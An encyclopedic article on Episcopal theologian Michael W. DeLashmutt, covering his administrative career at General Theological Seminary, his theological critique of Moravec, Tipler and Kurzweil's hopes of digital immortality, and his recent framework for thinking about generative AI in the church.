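# Michael W. DeLashmutt: his career and his theology of technology

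## Education, posts and publications

Michael W. DeLashmutt is an Episcopal priest and theologian at the General Theological Seminary in New York City. He wrote his doctorate on the theology of technology, and since 2025 he has written about generative AI and the church. In between, he worked mainly in administration, holding senior posts from 2010 at theological colleges in Britain and the United States. At General, he helped negotiate the agreement that allowed the seminary to survive.

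The Episcopal Church is the American branch of the Anglican Communion, the worldwide family of churches descended from the Church of England. A seminary is a graduate school that trains clergy. Its standard degree, the Master of Divinity, traditionally takes three years of full-time study in residence. The church has been shrinking for decades. The Washington Times (2023) reported that it had 1.52 million members in 2021, a fifth fewer than ten years earlier. Much of DeLashmutt's work as an administrator has been finding ways to train people for ministry with fewer students and less money.

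A theologian of technology asks what people expect their machines to do for them, and how those expectations compare with what a religious tradition teaches about God and human beings. Many of these expectations are modest, but an engineer who predicts that people will escape death by moving their minds into computers is making a claim about eschatology, the teaching about the final destiny of persons and the universe. Someone who holds that intelligence is what gives a person worth disagrees with the doctrine of the *imago Dei*, according to which God made human beings in the divine image. DeLashmutt's approach depends on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, which began with the reading of scripture and which later philosophers extended to actions and cultures. Applied to technology, it means asking what a device or a forecast means to the people who make it and live with it, as well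 as whether it works. In *A better life through information technology*, DeLashmutt (2006) proposed interpreting technology in this way and setting human creativity within God's own creative activity.

### Degrees and early posts

DeLashmutt took a BA in biblical literature and theology at Northwest University, a Pentecostal institution in Washington State, and an MA in theology at Fuller Theological Seminary, an evangelical school. He received his PhD from the University of Glasgow in 2006. *General Seminary appoints VP and dean of academic affairs* (2016), a press release from General Theological Seminary, has the fullest list of the posts he held next, in order but without dates.

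DeLashmutt was lecturer in the study of the Christian church in the University of Exeter's Department of Theology. The entry for his 2006 article in Exeter's research archive lists him at the University of Aberdeen when the article came out that June, but gives Exeter as his department. The archive added the article on 26 January 2009, so he arrived at Exeter between the middle of 2006 and the start of 2009. General Theological Seminary's staff profile, *The Rev. Michael W. DeLashmutt, PhD*, counts his years in senior leadership from 2010 and lists Sarum College first among the places where he spent them, which suggests that he left Exeter around then. He also earned a postgraduate certificate in academic practice from Exeter, a qualification in university teaching, and became a Fellow of the Higher Education Academy, a British professional body for university teachers.

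DeLashmutt was director of studies and deputy principal at Sarum College in Salisbury, England. He then moved to Luther Seminary in Saint Paul, Minnesota, as associate dean for first theological degrees, where he oversaw a "distributed learning" Master of Divinity that students could take mostly off campus. He next became vice president and academic dean of Trinity Lutheran College in Everett, Washington. He probably held both of these American jobs between the spring of 2011, when he seems still to have been in Britain, and April 2016, when General hired him.

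DeLashmutt's post at Luther was more relevant to his later career than its title suggests. According to the staff profile, his early research dealt with clergy training in the Church of England, particularly routes to ordination for people who would keep another job or serve without pay. Such people can rarely give up three years to live at a seminary. He had studied that problem and managed one solution to it at Luther before he came to a school that still assumed its students would live there.

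### Academic dean and acting president at General Seminary

DeLashmutt joined General Theological Seminary as vice president and dean of academic affairs. General Convention, the governing assembly of the Episcopal Church, founded the seminary in 1817, and it is the church's oldest. Besides the usual duties of an academic dean, he was responsible for developing new non-residential degrees and certificates for lay people, aimed at particular vocations.

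The first result was a Master of Arts in Ministry, which opened in 2018 with four students and was the seminary's first new degree in about twenty years. In *Mastering Ministry*, Blaney's profile for the Episcopal magazine *The Living Church*, DeLashmutt argued that full-time jobs for priests were growing scarce, so lay people would have to do more of the church's work and needed proper preparation for it. He also said that seminaries had inherited a model from Berlin in which students trained to be the intellectual leaders of their communities, and that practical education had suffered. The new degree therefore combined theology with leadership training, and it could be adapted to each student. One of the first four, a professional musician, composed and recorded songs on themes from the German theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg as his final project and wrote a short paper on how he had done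 it.

In its 2021 announcement *Michael DeLashmutt begins as Acting Dean & President*, General Theological Seminary credited him with completing a re-accreditation in 2016, replacing the student-records and online-learning systems in 2017, and launching a Doctor of Ministry in 2020. In 2019 he sought permission for a full distance-learning programme from the Association of Theological Schools, which accredits North American seminaries. When the pandemic began the next year, he worked with individual teachers on the move to remote classes. This account comes from his employer on his promotion and praises him generously, but the work it lists is specific.

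The promotion followed the departure of Kurt Dunkle, the dean and president who had hired him. Dunkle's eight years in office ended in May 2021, according to the seminary's report to The Episcopal Church (2022). As acting dean and president, DeLashmutt aimed to keep the seminary running and prepare for its next accreditation visit. He also planned to keep looking for partner institutions and to apply to the Lilly Endowment, an American foundation that funds religious education, for a $1 million grant towards a hybrid Master of Divinity.

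Finding a partner soon became urgent. General's enrollment fell from 150 students in autumn 2011 to 51 in autumn 2021. Its 2021–22 budget balanced at $6.8 million, but DeLashmutt expected annual shortfalls of $800,000 to $1.5 million after that, because gifts had fallen during the pandemic and the school had put off needed repairs to its Manhattan campus. "We can't make it alone, as a stand-alone institution," he said in Episcopal News Service's *Citing financial struggles, General Theological Seminary seeks affiliation with Virginia Theological Seminary* (2022).

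### The affiliation with Virginia and the hybrid degree

Virginia Theological Seminary, in Alexandria, is the largest and richest of the Episcopal seminaries. It had shared a project on church innovation with GTS since 2018, and the two schools announced talks about closer cooperation in January 2021, while Dunkle was still president of GTS. DeLashmutt inherited the negotiations, and their terms changed considerably under him. Dunkle had said that the partnership would work only because both schools were stable. Petersen recounted in *Partnership Ensures Survival of a Smaller GTS* that by June 2022 leaders of both schools were publicly expressing alarm.

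General Convention still had to approve any change to General's constitution and bylaws, and Virginia would not go ahead while the Convention held that power. General asked the Convention to give it up. DeLashmutt told a hearing that if the Convention refused, the school would shrink its campus and teach only in hybrid form or, failing that, sell or develop a significant part of the property and perhaps stop teaching for a time. The resolution passed in July without opposition.

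On 29 November 2022 General's trustees appointed Ian Markham, Virginia's president, as president of General too, and made DeLashmutt senior vice president and dean of the chapel. In General Theological Seminary's *General and Virginia Finalize Affiliation Agreement* (2022), the two schools promised to remain independent and grant their own degrees, with most teachers staying on one faculty or the other. The plan gave Virginia more control, however. Both boards would have the same members, 32 from Virginia and eight from General, and Virginia's heads of academic affairs and finance took on the same jobs at General. In return, Virginia agreed to support General's Master of Divinity for five years, The Washington Times reported. Markham and DeLashmutt had both rejected the word "subsidiary". Petersen granted that it might be legally wrong but thought it was an accurate description, which is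 hard to dispute given the makeup of the boards.

That degree was now almost everything General taught. In its hybrid form, students follow lectures and events online for most of the year and meet on campus for three intensive weeks, in September, January and May. The seminary planned to admit 15 students a year, each to finish in four years or less. It stopped admitting students to the three-year residential version, its other master's degrees and the Doctor of Ministry. The programs closed to new students included DeLashmutt's two new degrees, the Master of Arts in Ministry of 2018 and the doctorate of 2020.

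The change also meant giving up one of General's arguments for itself. As late as November 2020, Dunkle had held that a priest's formation, the growth of character and habits of prayer, happens almost entirely outside the classroom, in chapel and over meals, and so requires people to live together. DeLashmutt had made a similar point when Blaney visited, describing the daily lunch that students and teachers shared as a reflection of the eucharist, the church's ritual meal, and as part of learning theology. By 2022 he argued that many students across the country could not attend a residential seminary, or perhaps had no calling to, but still deserved an excellent education. He pointed out that only two people had begun the residential Master of Divinity in the autumn of 2021.

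There were only two entrants, which proves that demand had collapsed but not that online study forms priests as well as common life does. DeLashmutt does not answer that part of Dunkle's case in his reported remarks, though the three weeks on campus are a partial concession to it. In practice, the choice was between a hybrid seminary and almost no seminary.

### His present post

Markham was president and Melody Knowles, Virginia's academic head, was in charge of academic affairs, so DeLashmutt no longer held either of the two offices he had held since 2016. In his new post he was responsible for the Chapel of the Good Shepherd, the seminary's place of worship, and had a senior role in the administration. The work he talked about most at the time was repairing the chapel's tower and roof and restoring its interior.

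DeLashmutt's staff profile lists him as "Assistant Professor of Sacred Theology" at the top and "Associate Professor" in the text below. The second is correct, because General Theological Seminary brought back tenure-track appointments after the affiliation and later announced that it had granted him tenure and promoted him to associate professor. The most recent statement of his position is *The Rev. Dr. Michael W. DeLashmutt*, a short speaker's biography from Day1, a Christian broadcaster that carried one of his sermons in May 2026. It lists him as Dean of the Chapel and Associate Professor of Theology. It omits the title of senior vice president, which he still held in September 2025, but such a short biography is weak evidence that he has given it up.

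He is also a fellow of Auburn Theological Seminary, writes regularly for Religion News Service and publishes a newsletter called *Making Theology*. He is chief formation officer of Co-Creators, a nonprofit concerned with technology, creativity and Christian community.

### From Pentecostal ministry to the priesthood

DeLashmutt did most of this work as a layman. The Episcopal Church ordained him a priest in 2020, four years after he became academic dean. He also serves as priest associate at St Peter's, a parish in Chelsea, Manhattan. He told Blaney that he had been Methodist, then Baptist, then Pentecostal. At 19 he mostly stopped going to church, though he still felt drawn to some kind of ministry. While he was studying at Fuller, a friend took him to a Presbyterian service in Seattle, where he saw clergy in vestments and heard a set form of confession and absolution for the first time.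 He joined the Anglican Communion while living in Britain and was confirmed at Easter 2011.

DeLashmutt published an essay about his faith in *Earth and Altar*, an online magazine. According to the summary in Markham's *Academic writing and a faith journey* (2024), he was an associate pastor in a Pentecostal church, became sceptical, and then returned to faith through the writings of Rowan Williams, a theologian and Archbishop of Canterbury from 2002 to 2012. One chapter by Williams on the resurrection had an extraordinary effect on him.

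The turning point is an act of worship in the interview with Blaney and a piece of theology in the essay. The two accounts are compatible, and together they help explain why DeLashmutt starts from tradition. He described liturgy, the fixed order of a service, as something that "catches us when we stumble". Its words come from scripture and are there when a person has none. On this view, a believer first receives a tradition and then thinks within it. His theology of technology likewise judges technology by what Christians already confess.

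### Publications outside technology

Besides the research on clergy training, DeLashmutt has published on popular culture and on Paul Ricoeur, a French philosopher and one of the chief modern writers on hermeneutics. Ricoeur argued that people come to understand themselves through stories, symbols and texts, and seldom through direct introspection. A theologian who takes that seriously can study films and songs as places where people work out what matters to them, and has no obvious reason to exclude the tools people use.

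DeLashmutt's *A Lived Theology of Everyday Life* (2025) brought two decades of such interests together for a wider readership. Cascade Books published the 178-page book on 18 September 2025. DeLashmutt argues that people can meet God in work, culture and relationships as well as in worship, and that theology is therefore more a practice of daily life than an abstract exercise. The book begins with a section on method, then turns to the places where people find meaning, to work and play, and finally to life in institutions.

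The method owes much to Paul Tillich, the German-American theologian on whom DeLashmutt had also drawn in his doctorate. In what Tillich called the method of correlation, the theologian first studies a situation to find the question it raises about human existence, and then answers that question from the Christian message. For instance, people know that they will die, which raises the question of what could sustain existence against nothingness. Tillich's answer was God, understood as the ground of being. The question affects the form of the answer, but the content has to come from revelation. This method gives a theologian a reason to look closely at an office or a football match, because questions about human existence arise there.

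In a notice with the same title as the book, *A Lived Theology of Everyday Life*, Markham (2025) singled out the explanation of Tillich as outstanding. He also praised the treatment of subjects from sport to administration, in which DeLashmutt had worked for fifteen years by the time the book came out. He liked the personal passages too, including one on the John Deere tractor dealership that DeLashmutt's father ran in Iowa. Markham is the president of DeLashmutt's seminary and was congratulating a colleague, so his notice is a better guide to the book's contents than to its quality.

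## The critique of Moravec, Tipler and Kurzweil

In November 2005, while finishing his doctorate, DeLashmutt gave a paper in Philadelphia on three writers who expected computers to defeat death: the roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University, the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler of Tulane University, and the engineer and inventor Ray Kurzweil. He turned the paper into two articles. *A better life through information technology* came out in June 2006 in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, while he was teaching at Aberdeen. *Immanence for Transcendence*, in the journal *Golem*, covered the same three men and dealt more with the practical harm he thought their ideas did.

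### Speculative science and posthumanism

DeLashmutt calls this kind of writing speculative science, meaning scientific reflection mainly about future discoveries. He distinguishes it from the thought experiment, in which a scientist reasons through an imaginary case instead of making an observation. Nobody believes that Schrödinger's cat, which quantum theory seems to leave both alive and dead, really exists. He suggests that a speculative scientist might reply that physics is incomplete and that such cats may yet be found. The comparison is a little unfair, since a dated forecast can turn out false.

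He also distinguishes speculative science from science fiction. A novelist invents a future and looks back from it, which can make the present look strange and open to criticism. Speculative scientists instead extend present trends. DeLashmutt wrote in *Golem* that a reader sees only "a projection of oneself" in their posthumans.

DeLashmutt uses "posthumanism" to mean the belief that people will use technology to become, or to create, the next stage of evolution. The word also covers a philosophical attack on humanism by writers such as Michel Foucault and Donna Haraway, which he mostly sets aside. Tirosh-Samuelson (2012), in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, makes much the same distinction and observes that the two groups rarely talk to each other. The philosophers reject the Enlightenment's confidence in reason, while the engineers want to take it further. She uses "transhumanism"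 for the project of getting from the human to the posthuman.

### What the three men predict

Moravec set out his forecast in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). He thought that people have Stone Age brains, suited to villages of about 200, and struggle in cities of millions. He called them "uncomfortable half-breeds" because they already live partly through machines. Robots now extend human action into places that would kill a person, such as outer space or the inside of a forge. Moravec wrote that a person survives if the patterns and processes of the mind survive, and that "the rest is mere jelly". He expected people eventually to move their minds into robots and leave their bodies behind.

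Moravec also expected humanity to be "swept away by the tide of cultural change" and supplanted by the machines it had made. DeLashmutt quotes the passage as evidence of a misplaced hope, but he does not treat the prospect as a danger or ask how anyone might prevent it. Moravec was calm about it because he regarded the robots as humanity's descendants. Others have been less comfortable. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman calls the fate of *Homo sapiens* in the meantime "a daunting question". Geraci and Robinson (2019) point out in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* that many people now interpret developments in AI with human extinction in mind.

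Tipler's *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) is the strangest and most ambitious of the three forecasts. He defined life as information processing and a person as a computer program that can pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to pass for human. He predicted that space probes carrying such programs would leave the earth before the sun dies and, over immense periods, turn the matter of the universe into one great computer. The universe would then stop expanding and collapse to a single point, which he called the Omega Point.

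Tipler thought the collapse would release unlimited energy and let the computer run faster and faster. A mind inside the computer would measure its life by how many steps of thought it completed, however few seconds they took. If each step takes half as long as the one before, an endless series of steps fits into a finite time, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. The minds would therefore live for ever by their own reckoning, and the computer could reconstruct the dead from information about them. Intelligence would by then fill the cosmos and have the traditional attributes of God. Tipler took the term Omega Point from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who had used it to mean the fulfilment of history in Christ.

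In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) Kurzweil predicted a more gradual merger. Keyboards would disappear, and displays would move into the eye and then into the brain. People would spend so much of their lives in virtual surroundings that moving the mind into a computer would be only one more step. Other minds would arise independently in the machines. Kurzweil used the term "singularity" for the point at which human and technological evolution merge and progress accelerates without limit. *The Fantastic Voyage* (2004), which he wrote with Terry Grossman, covers the diet and habits that might keep readers alive until then.

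### From patterns to ultimate concern

DeLashmutt does not number the steps of his argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Moravec, Tipler and Kurzweil treat a person as a pattern of information.
2. They expect technology to carry that pattern past death.
3. Technology therefore bears their ultimate concern, Tillich's term for whatever a person treats as mattering unconditionally.
4. Nothing finite can rightly bear ultimate concern.
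5. Theirs is therefore an inauthentic theology.

The three men clearly hold the pattern view. "The pattern is what's important, not the substrate," Tipler wrote. DeLashmutt objects that they leave out the body, the community and the spiritual life, and other theologians have since raised similar objections. Sloane argues in *Disposable Bodies, Disabled Minds, and Christian Hope* that virtual futures make the resurrection of the body unnecessary and would exclude people with severe intellectual disabilities. The Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences (CTNS) in Berkeley mentions "patternism" as a name for the view and worries that uploading would impose it by brute force.

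The view has serious defenders, however. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is the continuity of memory, character and intention, whatever causes it. On that account, a good enough copy would give a person what they want from staying alive. Parfit also discussed at length the well-known difficulty that a machine could make two copies, which cannot both be the same person as the original. He concluded that identity matters less than people suppose. Christians have used the idea of a pattern too. John Polkinghorne, a physicist and Anglican priest, thought of the soul as an information-bearing pattern that God remembers and will embody again.

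DeLashmutt says that one can dismiss Moravec's optimism on philosophical grounds, but he gives little argument for this. More argument is unnecessary, because his case depends only on the three men holding the pattern view, whether or not that view is true. He began his research thinking that their reductive account of the person was the main problem, but later decided that the role they gave to technology mattered more.

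### Whether the technology could do it

Kurzweil expects technology to carry a person's pattern past death. DeLashmutt accuses him of reasoning that because people need to overcome death, technology must be able to do it. He adds that Kurzweil "bases the entirety of his speculative science" on Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles about every two years. Most experts, including Gordon Moore, did not expect the rule to hold forever.

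That is a mistake. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), an essay in DeLashmutt's own bibliography, Kurzweil treated Moore's law as the fifth stage of a longer trend. Electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors had each been replaced by something faster, and he expected three-dimensional computing to follow when flat chips reached their limits. He still relied on that trend in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The end of Moore's law would therefore not refute him, but DeLashmutt's more general complaint, that Kurzweil trusts past progress to continue, still applies. Cheap computing also would not by itself show that an uploaded mind is conscious or the same person.

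Tipler's forecast has a more serious problem, which DeLashmutt does not mention. It requires the universe to collapse, because the collapse would power the endless computation. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. In the standard model of cosmology, a constant dark energy causes this acceleration, so the expansion will never reverse and there will be no Omega Point. A collapse remains possible if dark energy changes enough over time. The DESI galaxy survey reported some evidence in 2024 and 2025 that dark energy is weakening, but weakening alone would not make the universe contract.

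DeLashmutt wanted to know why engineers were making promises about eternity at all, and he may have left out questions of feasibility because he thought them less pressing. But whether a hope is misplaced depends partly on whether it could come true, and in Tipler's case a sceptic can reach DeLashmutt's conclusion more directly through the physics.

### How a tool becomes an object of faith

DeLashmutt holds that technologies are tools with no fixed essence, whose meaning comes from how people design and use them. To explain how people could still come to worship them, he distinguishes a technology's effect, what it does to the world, from its "affect", the feelings it arouses. In an example he borrows from Tillich, it is reasonable to feel awe at a great ship or an aeroplane, so long as the awe extends to the people who made it and sail or fly it. When people feel awe at the object alone,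 they are praising a creation and forgetting its creator.

DeLashmutt contrasts these writers with Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener argued that machines able to learn and reproduce would unsettle religious beliefs about human uniqueness. He never suggested that such machines could replace God, and he wanted them to serve human needs. DeLashmutt thinks that later AI research lost this restraint and encouraged cybernetic totalism, the belief that computation is the best way to understand the self and the world.

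The evidence that technology is an object of ultimate concern is good for Kurzweil and Tipler but weaker for Moravec. Kurzweil said that the purpose of life is to evolve and that freeing the mind from its physical limits is the necessary next step. Tipler promised to make heaven "as real as the electron". Moravec expected minds to move into robots, but people with pacemakers also expect a machine to save their lives without treating it as a god.

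Some believers also deny that they have to choose between God and technology. Tirosh-Samuelson describes Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian thinker in the Orthodox tradition, who believed that God had given humans the task of raising the dead through science. She also discusses the Mormon Transhumanist Association, whose members support radical enhancement because their church teaches the eternal progress of human beings. A Christian discussion paper by ISCAST (2025) has a chapter on Christian transhumanism that looks for common ground between the two movements. If God works through engineers, a person can hope for a great deal from engineering and still trust finally in God. DeLashmutt rules this out for the resurrection, which he expects only from a direct act of God, but Fedorov held a different doctrine on this point.

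### The norm and those who do not share it

Tillich claimed that nothing finite can bear ultimate concern. In his doctoral thesis, *Sketches Towards a Theology of Technology*, DeLashmutt (2006) used this claim to argue that a theology is authentic if it points beyond itself to the transcendent and infinite. Neither a computer nor a civilisation of computers meets this test, however long it lasts.

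This step of the argument works only for people who accept the norm. Someone who believes that nature is all there is has only finite things to hope for, and will take the charge of inauthenticity as a complaint that they are not religious. *The Desire to Upload* (2023), a Boston University dissertation on transhumanists' advocacy of life extension, argues that the real conflict between theology and transhumanism is over supernaturalism. That seems right about DeLashmutt's argument, because at this point he and Kurzweil disagree about whether God exists, which facts about computers cannot settle.

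In *Golem*, DeLashmutt asks what practical difference it makes if a theology fails to point beyond itself, and answers that the depth of a theology affects its ethics. If he can show that the hope of uploading makes people behave worse, unbelievers have a reason to take his critique seriously.

### Selfishness, the present and the conquest of death

DeLashmutt ends the *Zygon* article by charging speculative scientists with three errors. They are certain that information technology will deliver what they promise, they accept the myth of technological progress uncritically, and they think that technology, as a myth, can answer to ultimate concern. He traces all three errors to one fault, valuing one's own life above the lives of others. He writes that seeking radical life extension denies death and so is "ultimately self-centered". He supports this by quoting the political theorist Francis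 Fukuyama, who thought that people who have never confronted suffering or death have no depth and lack what connects them to everyone else.

This is the weakest part of the critique. People want longer lives for their parents and children as well as for themselves. Kurzweil spent much of his career on devices for disabled people, including the first machine to read print aloud, and Tirosh-Samuelson reports that he has speculated about using technology to bring back his dead father. The resurrection Tipler describes is for the dead in general. A person who lived for a thousand years would have many occasions to suffer and grieve. And if wanting to live for ever is selfish, the charge would seem to apply to Christians who hope for eternal life.

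A better version of the charge would be about resources. Tirosh-Samuelson complains that the effort to build faster, stronger and smarter people takes money from other ways of improving human life, and that transhumanists talk of benefiting humanity but have yet to turn this into social action. Even this is an objection to how people pursue life extension, so a fairer programme could answer it. The theologian Peters (2024), in *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity*, is wary of "messianic hubris" but asks whether Christians might use enhancement technology for wider human flourishing.

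The *Golem* article has a stronger ethical argument. If human beings are only raw material for their successors, DeLashmutt argues, people alive now matter only as a stage on the way to them. Moravec's remark about half-breeds shows how easily a forecaster can start talking like that. DeLashmutt admits that Christians have a similar temptation. Paul, Teilhard and Pannenberg all look to the future to explain what human beings are, and Christians expect the resurrection of the body to bring what he calls "a divinely fashioned posthumanity". But in his view, the present has a worth of its own in Pannenberg's theology because the kingdom of God is already present with its full authority. An unbeliever could reach the same practical conclusion simply by holding that people matter now.

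Both articles also distinguish postponing death from conquering it. Uploading at best delays death, because the machine that holds the mind will eventually fail. In Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, death loses its power because Christ went through it and rose. A Christian therefore has to die to be transformed, and DeLashmutt says that avoiding death is "tantamount to an avoidance of salvation". Taken literally, that would count against ordinary medicine, though he is objecting to postponing death forever. The distinction fits Kurzweil's health advice very well, but it fits Tipler less well, since Tipler promised a life with no last moment. DeLashmutt replies to Tipler that endless time is still only "continued finitude", more of the same existence without the transformation that Christians expect.

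### Pannenberg and Bonting

Tipler claimed the support of a leading theologian, Pannenberg, who had written that God preserves the identity of each person. Tipler took this to mean much the same as his own theory that a computer would reconstruct people at the Omega Point. In a 1997 statement, which Tipler put on his website, Pannenberg wrote that Christians do not need the difficult route through computer-based life, because communion with the risen Christ is enough for their hope. But he accepted that life in the universe might still develop as Tipler described.

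Sjoerd Bonting, a biochemist and Anglican priest, criticised Pannenberg for conceding even that much. He argued that science is by definition limited to this world, while theology deals with what transcends it, so Tipler cannot build a valid theology out of physics. Pannenberg replied that if this separation rules out scientific claims about God, it also rules out theological claims about the world, and Christians could no longer say that their hope concerns the whole universe.

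DeLashmutt agrees with Pannenberg that Bonting's division would leave theology powerless, as would be expected of a theologian who wants to interpret technology. But he rejects Pannenberg's approval of Tipler, "no matter how caged it may appear". In his view, Tipler attributes a fixed essence to technology, reduces reality to computation and puts human technique in the place of God. His disagreement with Pannenberg is smaller than it sounds, because Pannenberg allowed that Tipler might be right about the future of life but told Christians to rest their hope on something else, as DeLashmutt also does.

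### Reception

DeLashmutt wrote that academic theologians had given the three men surprisingly little critical attention. That was an exaggeration even in 2006. Birtel had already assessed Tipler and his critics in *Contributions of Tipler's Omega Point Theory*, published in *Zygon*, and the theologian Noreen Herzfeld had compared "cybernetic immortality" with Christian resurrection in a 2002 essay.

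DeLashmutt's article seems to have had little influence on later debate, even in the journal that published it. When Tirosh-Samuelson argued in *Zygon* in 2012 that transhumanists give technology the power to save, she did not cite him. In a short history of work on AI and religion for the same journal in 2019, Geraci and Robinson named Herzfeld and several other *Zygon* authors, but not DeLashmutt. Calvin University's online collection on faith and technology does list the article as DeLashmutt (2006), but gives the heading of its section of the journal, *Perspectives on Techno-science and Human Nature*, as its title.

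Robert Geraci's account became more widely used than DeLashmutt's. In articles from 2006 and a 2010 book, Geraci showed how closely Moravec and Kurzweil follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses: believers feel alienated from a flawed world and its mortal bodies, and expect a glorious new world in which they will live transformed. He called the movement "Apocalyptic AI". A historian or sociologist can use that description without deciding whether the hope is authentic, whereas DeLashmutt's verdict depends on a Christian norm. This may be one reason Geraci's work spread more widely. Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), for example, uses Geraci as its source on Moravec and Kurzweil's promise to free the mind from the body.

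## Generative AI, human nature and the church

On 3 September 2025 DeLashmutt gave a ten-minute talk at Faithful Futures, a conference on AI that four American Protestant denominations held in Minneapolis. He asked what happens to theology "when the appearance of intelligence is no longer uniquely human". He was referring to generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, which write text or make images on request. About 60 people attended the conference and another 300 signed up to watch online (Paulsen, *Faith leaders bring ethical concerns, curiosity to AI debate at multi-denominational conference*, 2025). In August 2026, more than 500 church leaders came to a summit in Nashville involving the same four denominations (UM News, *Summit probes the danger and benefits of AI*, 2026).

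In *Theology After Intelligence*, the published version of the talk, DeLashmutt traced his question to a 2022 meeting of seminary deans. One of them, mostly out of mischief, had ChatGPT write the group a poem. It was clever and a little funny, and some of the deans laughed nervously. DeLashmutt thought the poem unsettled them because it felt as if it was written to them.

### Thin anthropology

In theology, an anthropology is an account of what human beings are, and DeLashmutt calls one thin if it reduces them to intelligence, autonomy or productivity. If being human only means thinking, a machine that imitates thought seems to have become human. He believes that everyday speech encourages this mistake, since people describe the brain as a computer and memory as storage. The writers he criticised in 2006, who hoped to upload their minds, had an extremely thin anthropology. He now finds a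 milder form of this view among people who don't share that hope.

He contrasts it with several fuller accounts of personhood. The Hebrew scriptures describe a person as *nephesh*, a living being in whom body and spirit belong together. Orthodox theologians hold that to be a person is to exist in relation, as the Father, Son and Spirit do. Pannenberg called human beings "exocentric", meaning that openness to others defines them more than inner consciousness does. DeLashmutt also draws on three feminist and liberation theologians. Rosemary Radford Ruether wrote about the body and ecology, Delores Williams wrote about how Black women survived oppression, and Ada María Isasi-Díaz looked for personhood in practices of solidarity.

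These accounts do not add up to one definition. Genesis also uses *nephesh* of fish and birds, so the word separates living creatures from machines but not people from animals. But none of the accounts makes intelligence alone the test of being human, and this helps DeLashmutt because his view does not have to depend on any forecast about AI. Someone who bases human dignity on a task that computers cannot do must give up that argument once a computer does it. He concludes that the risk is that people will forget what they are, not that machines will become human.

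He applied the idea to the tower of Babel in *This is Not an A.I. Sermon* (2026), broadcast for Pentecost in May. In Genesis 11 people build a city and a tower to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered. DeLashmutt finds fear in the story, which preachers usually treat as a warning about pride. A name in scripture means identity and a future, and the builders are afraid of disappearing. He says their mistake is to believe that a human being is someone who secures a place in the world by making things. People who still believe this see a fluent machine as a rival: "If I am my output, then anything that can outproduce me threatens me."

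At Pentecost, by contrast, the Spirit comes down to people who have built nothing, and each hears in their own language. DeLashmutt takes this to mean that human worth is a gift. The image of God is a share in God's life, so AI cannot threaten that image, though it can expose how poorly people have imagined it.

This explanation of why people fear AI is incomplete. A translator may worry that a language model will leave them unable to pay the rent, without holding any mistaken view of human nature. DeLashmutt had spoken about lost jobs in Minneapolis, but the sermon treats the anxiety almost entirely as a spiritual problem.

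### Grounded Critical Use Theory

The talk also introduced DeLashmutt's framework for judging particular technologies, which he calls Grounded Critical Use Theory, or GCUT. It is "grounded" because technology belongs to God's creation and needs a theological interpretation. It is "critical" because making things is morally ambiguous and because economic and political interests shape what people make. It is a theory of "use" because technologies get their meaning in practice, from how communities receive and interpret them. DeLashmutt gave it five principles:

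1. Using tools is human. People make ploughs and printing presses as creatures in God's image.
2. Tools carry human brokenness. AI inherits the biases and inequities of the society that builds it.
3. Good tools disappear. Smartphones have changed people's sense of time and attention, and a tool shapes people most when they have stopped noticing it.
4. Technology shifts vision. People who talk about memory as storage begin to see themselves as machines.
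5. There is no "virtual". A chatbot depends on a server farm that burns coal and consumes water.

His work outside the seminary fits the first principle. He has a post at Co-Creators and, according to Day1, co-founded Potter & The Priest Studio, a ministry about the spiritual significance of craft.

On the fourth principle, DeLashmutt changed his mind. In 2006 he called technology neutral and criticized the German philosopher Martin Heidegger's account of it. In 2025 he said technology is not neutral and cited Heidegger with approval for calling it a "way of revealing". He also cited two American philosophers, Don Ihde, who studied how instruments mediate what people perceive, and Andrew Feenberg, who studied how designs embed power. In *Faith, Formation, and the Algorithm*, DeLashmutt (2026) again denied that technology is a neutral tool, and he also denied that it is an inevitable force.

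The change is smaller than it looks. DeLashmutt still holds that use gives technology its meaning, but he now adds that a tool has something built into it before anyone uses it and that it changes the user. His approval of Heidegger is harder to explain, because the phrase about revealing comes from an essay in which Heidegger was looking for the essence of technology, and DeLashmutt had denied that there is one. He may be reading Heidegger through Ihde and Feenberg, who both learned from Heidegger but rejected the single essence and asked what particular technologies do. He does not spell this out. He also keeps some of his older view in the Babel sermon, where he says that the problem is the builders' assumptions and not the tower, though by his own second and fourth principles the tower could be part of the problem too.

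So far GCUT gives people a list of things to look for but little help in deciding. A parish considering a chatbot for its website learns that the chatbot will have biases, will do some ecological harm and may do some good, but not how to weigh these against each other. At the same conference, Scott Lyon, who founded a company that makes digital tools for spiritual growth, offered a "spectrum of trust", which is cruder but easier to apply. As Paulsen reported it, a church might let AI tidy a mailing list but should be extremely cautious about letting an AI agent evangelise strangers on social networks by itself.

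DeLashmutt plans to develop the framework in a book, *Theology and Technology: After Intelligence*, which he wrote in January 2026 that he was completing. He planned to place AI in a history of Christian media from letters carried on Roman roads to digital platforms, and to draw on anthropology, cybernetics and the philosophy of technology. The book had apparently not come out by July, when the author's note to one of his essays named *A Lived Theology of Everyday Life* as his most recent book. The note still listed him as senior vice president at General.

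### Preaching, pastoral care and work

DeLashmutt argues that ministry is "presence", which means being bodily with people in worship and in trouble, rather than content or therapy. He told the conference that a machine could produce sermons faster than a priest if sermons were only content, and could offer steadier pastoral care if that care were only a kind of therapy.

DeLashmutt accepts that AI may help with an outline or even a draft sermon, but he fears that a preacher who relies on it too much misses a chance to wrestle with God in prayer and study. This objection would hold even if AI wrote better sermons than any priest. It does not make clear, however, how much help is too much. Much of the wrestling happens while writing the first draft, so a preacher who lets AI write that draft already loses much of the chance he wants to protect.

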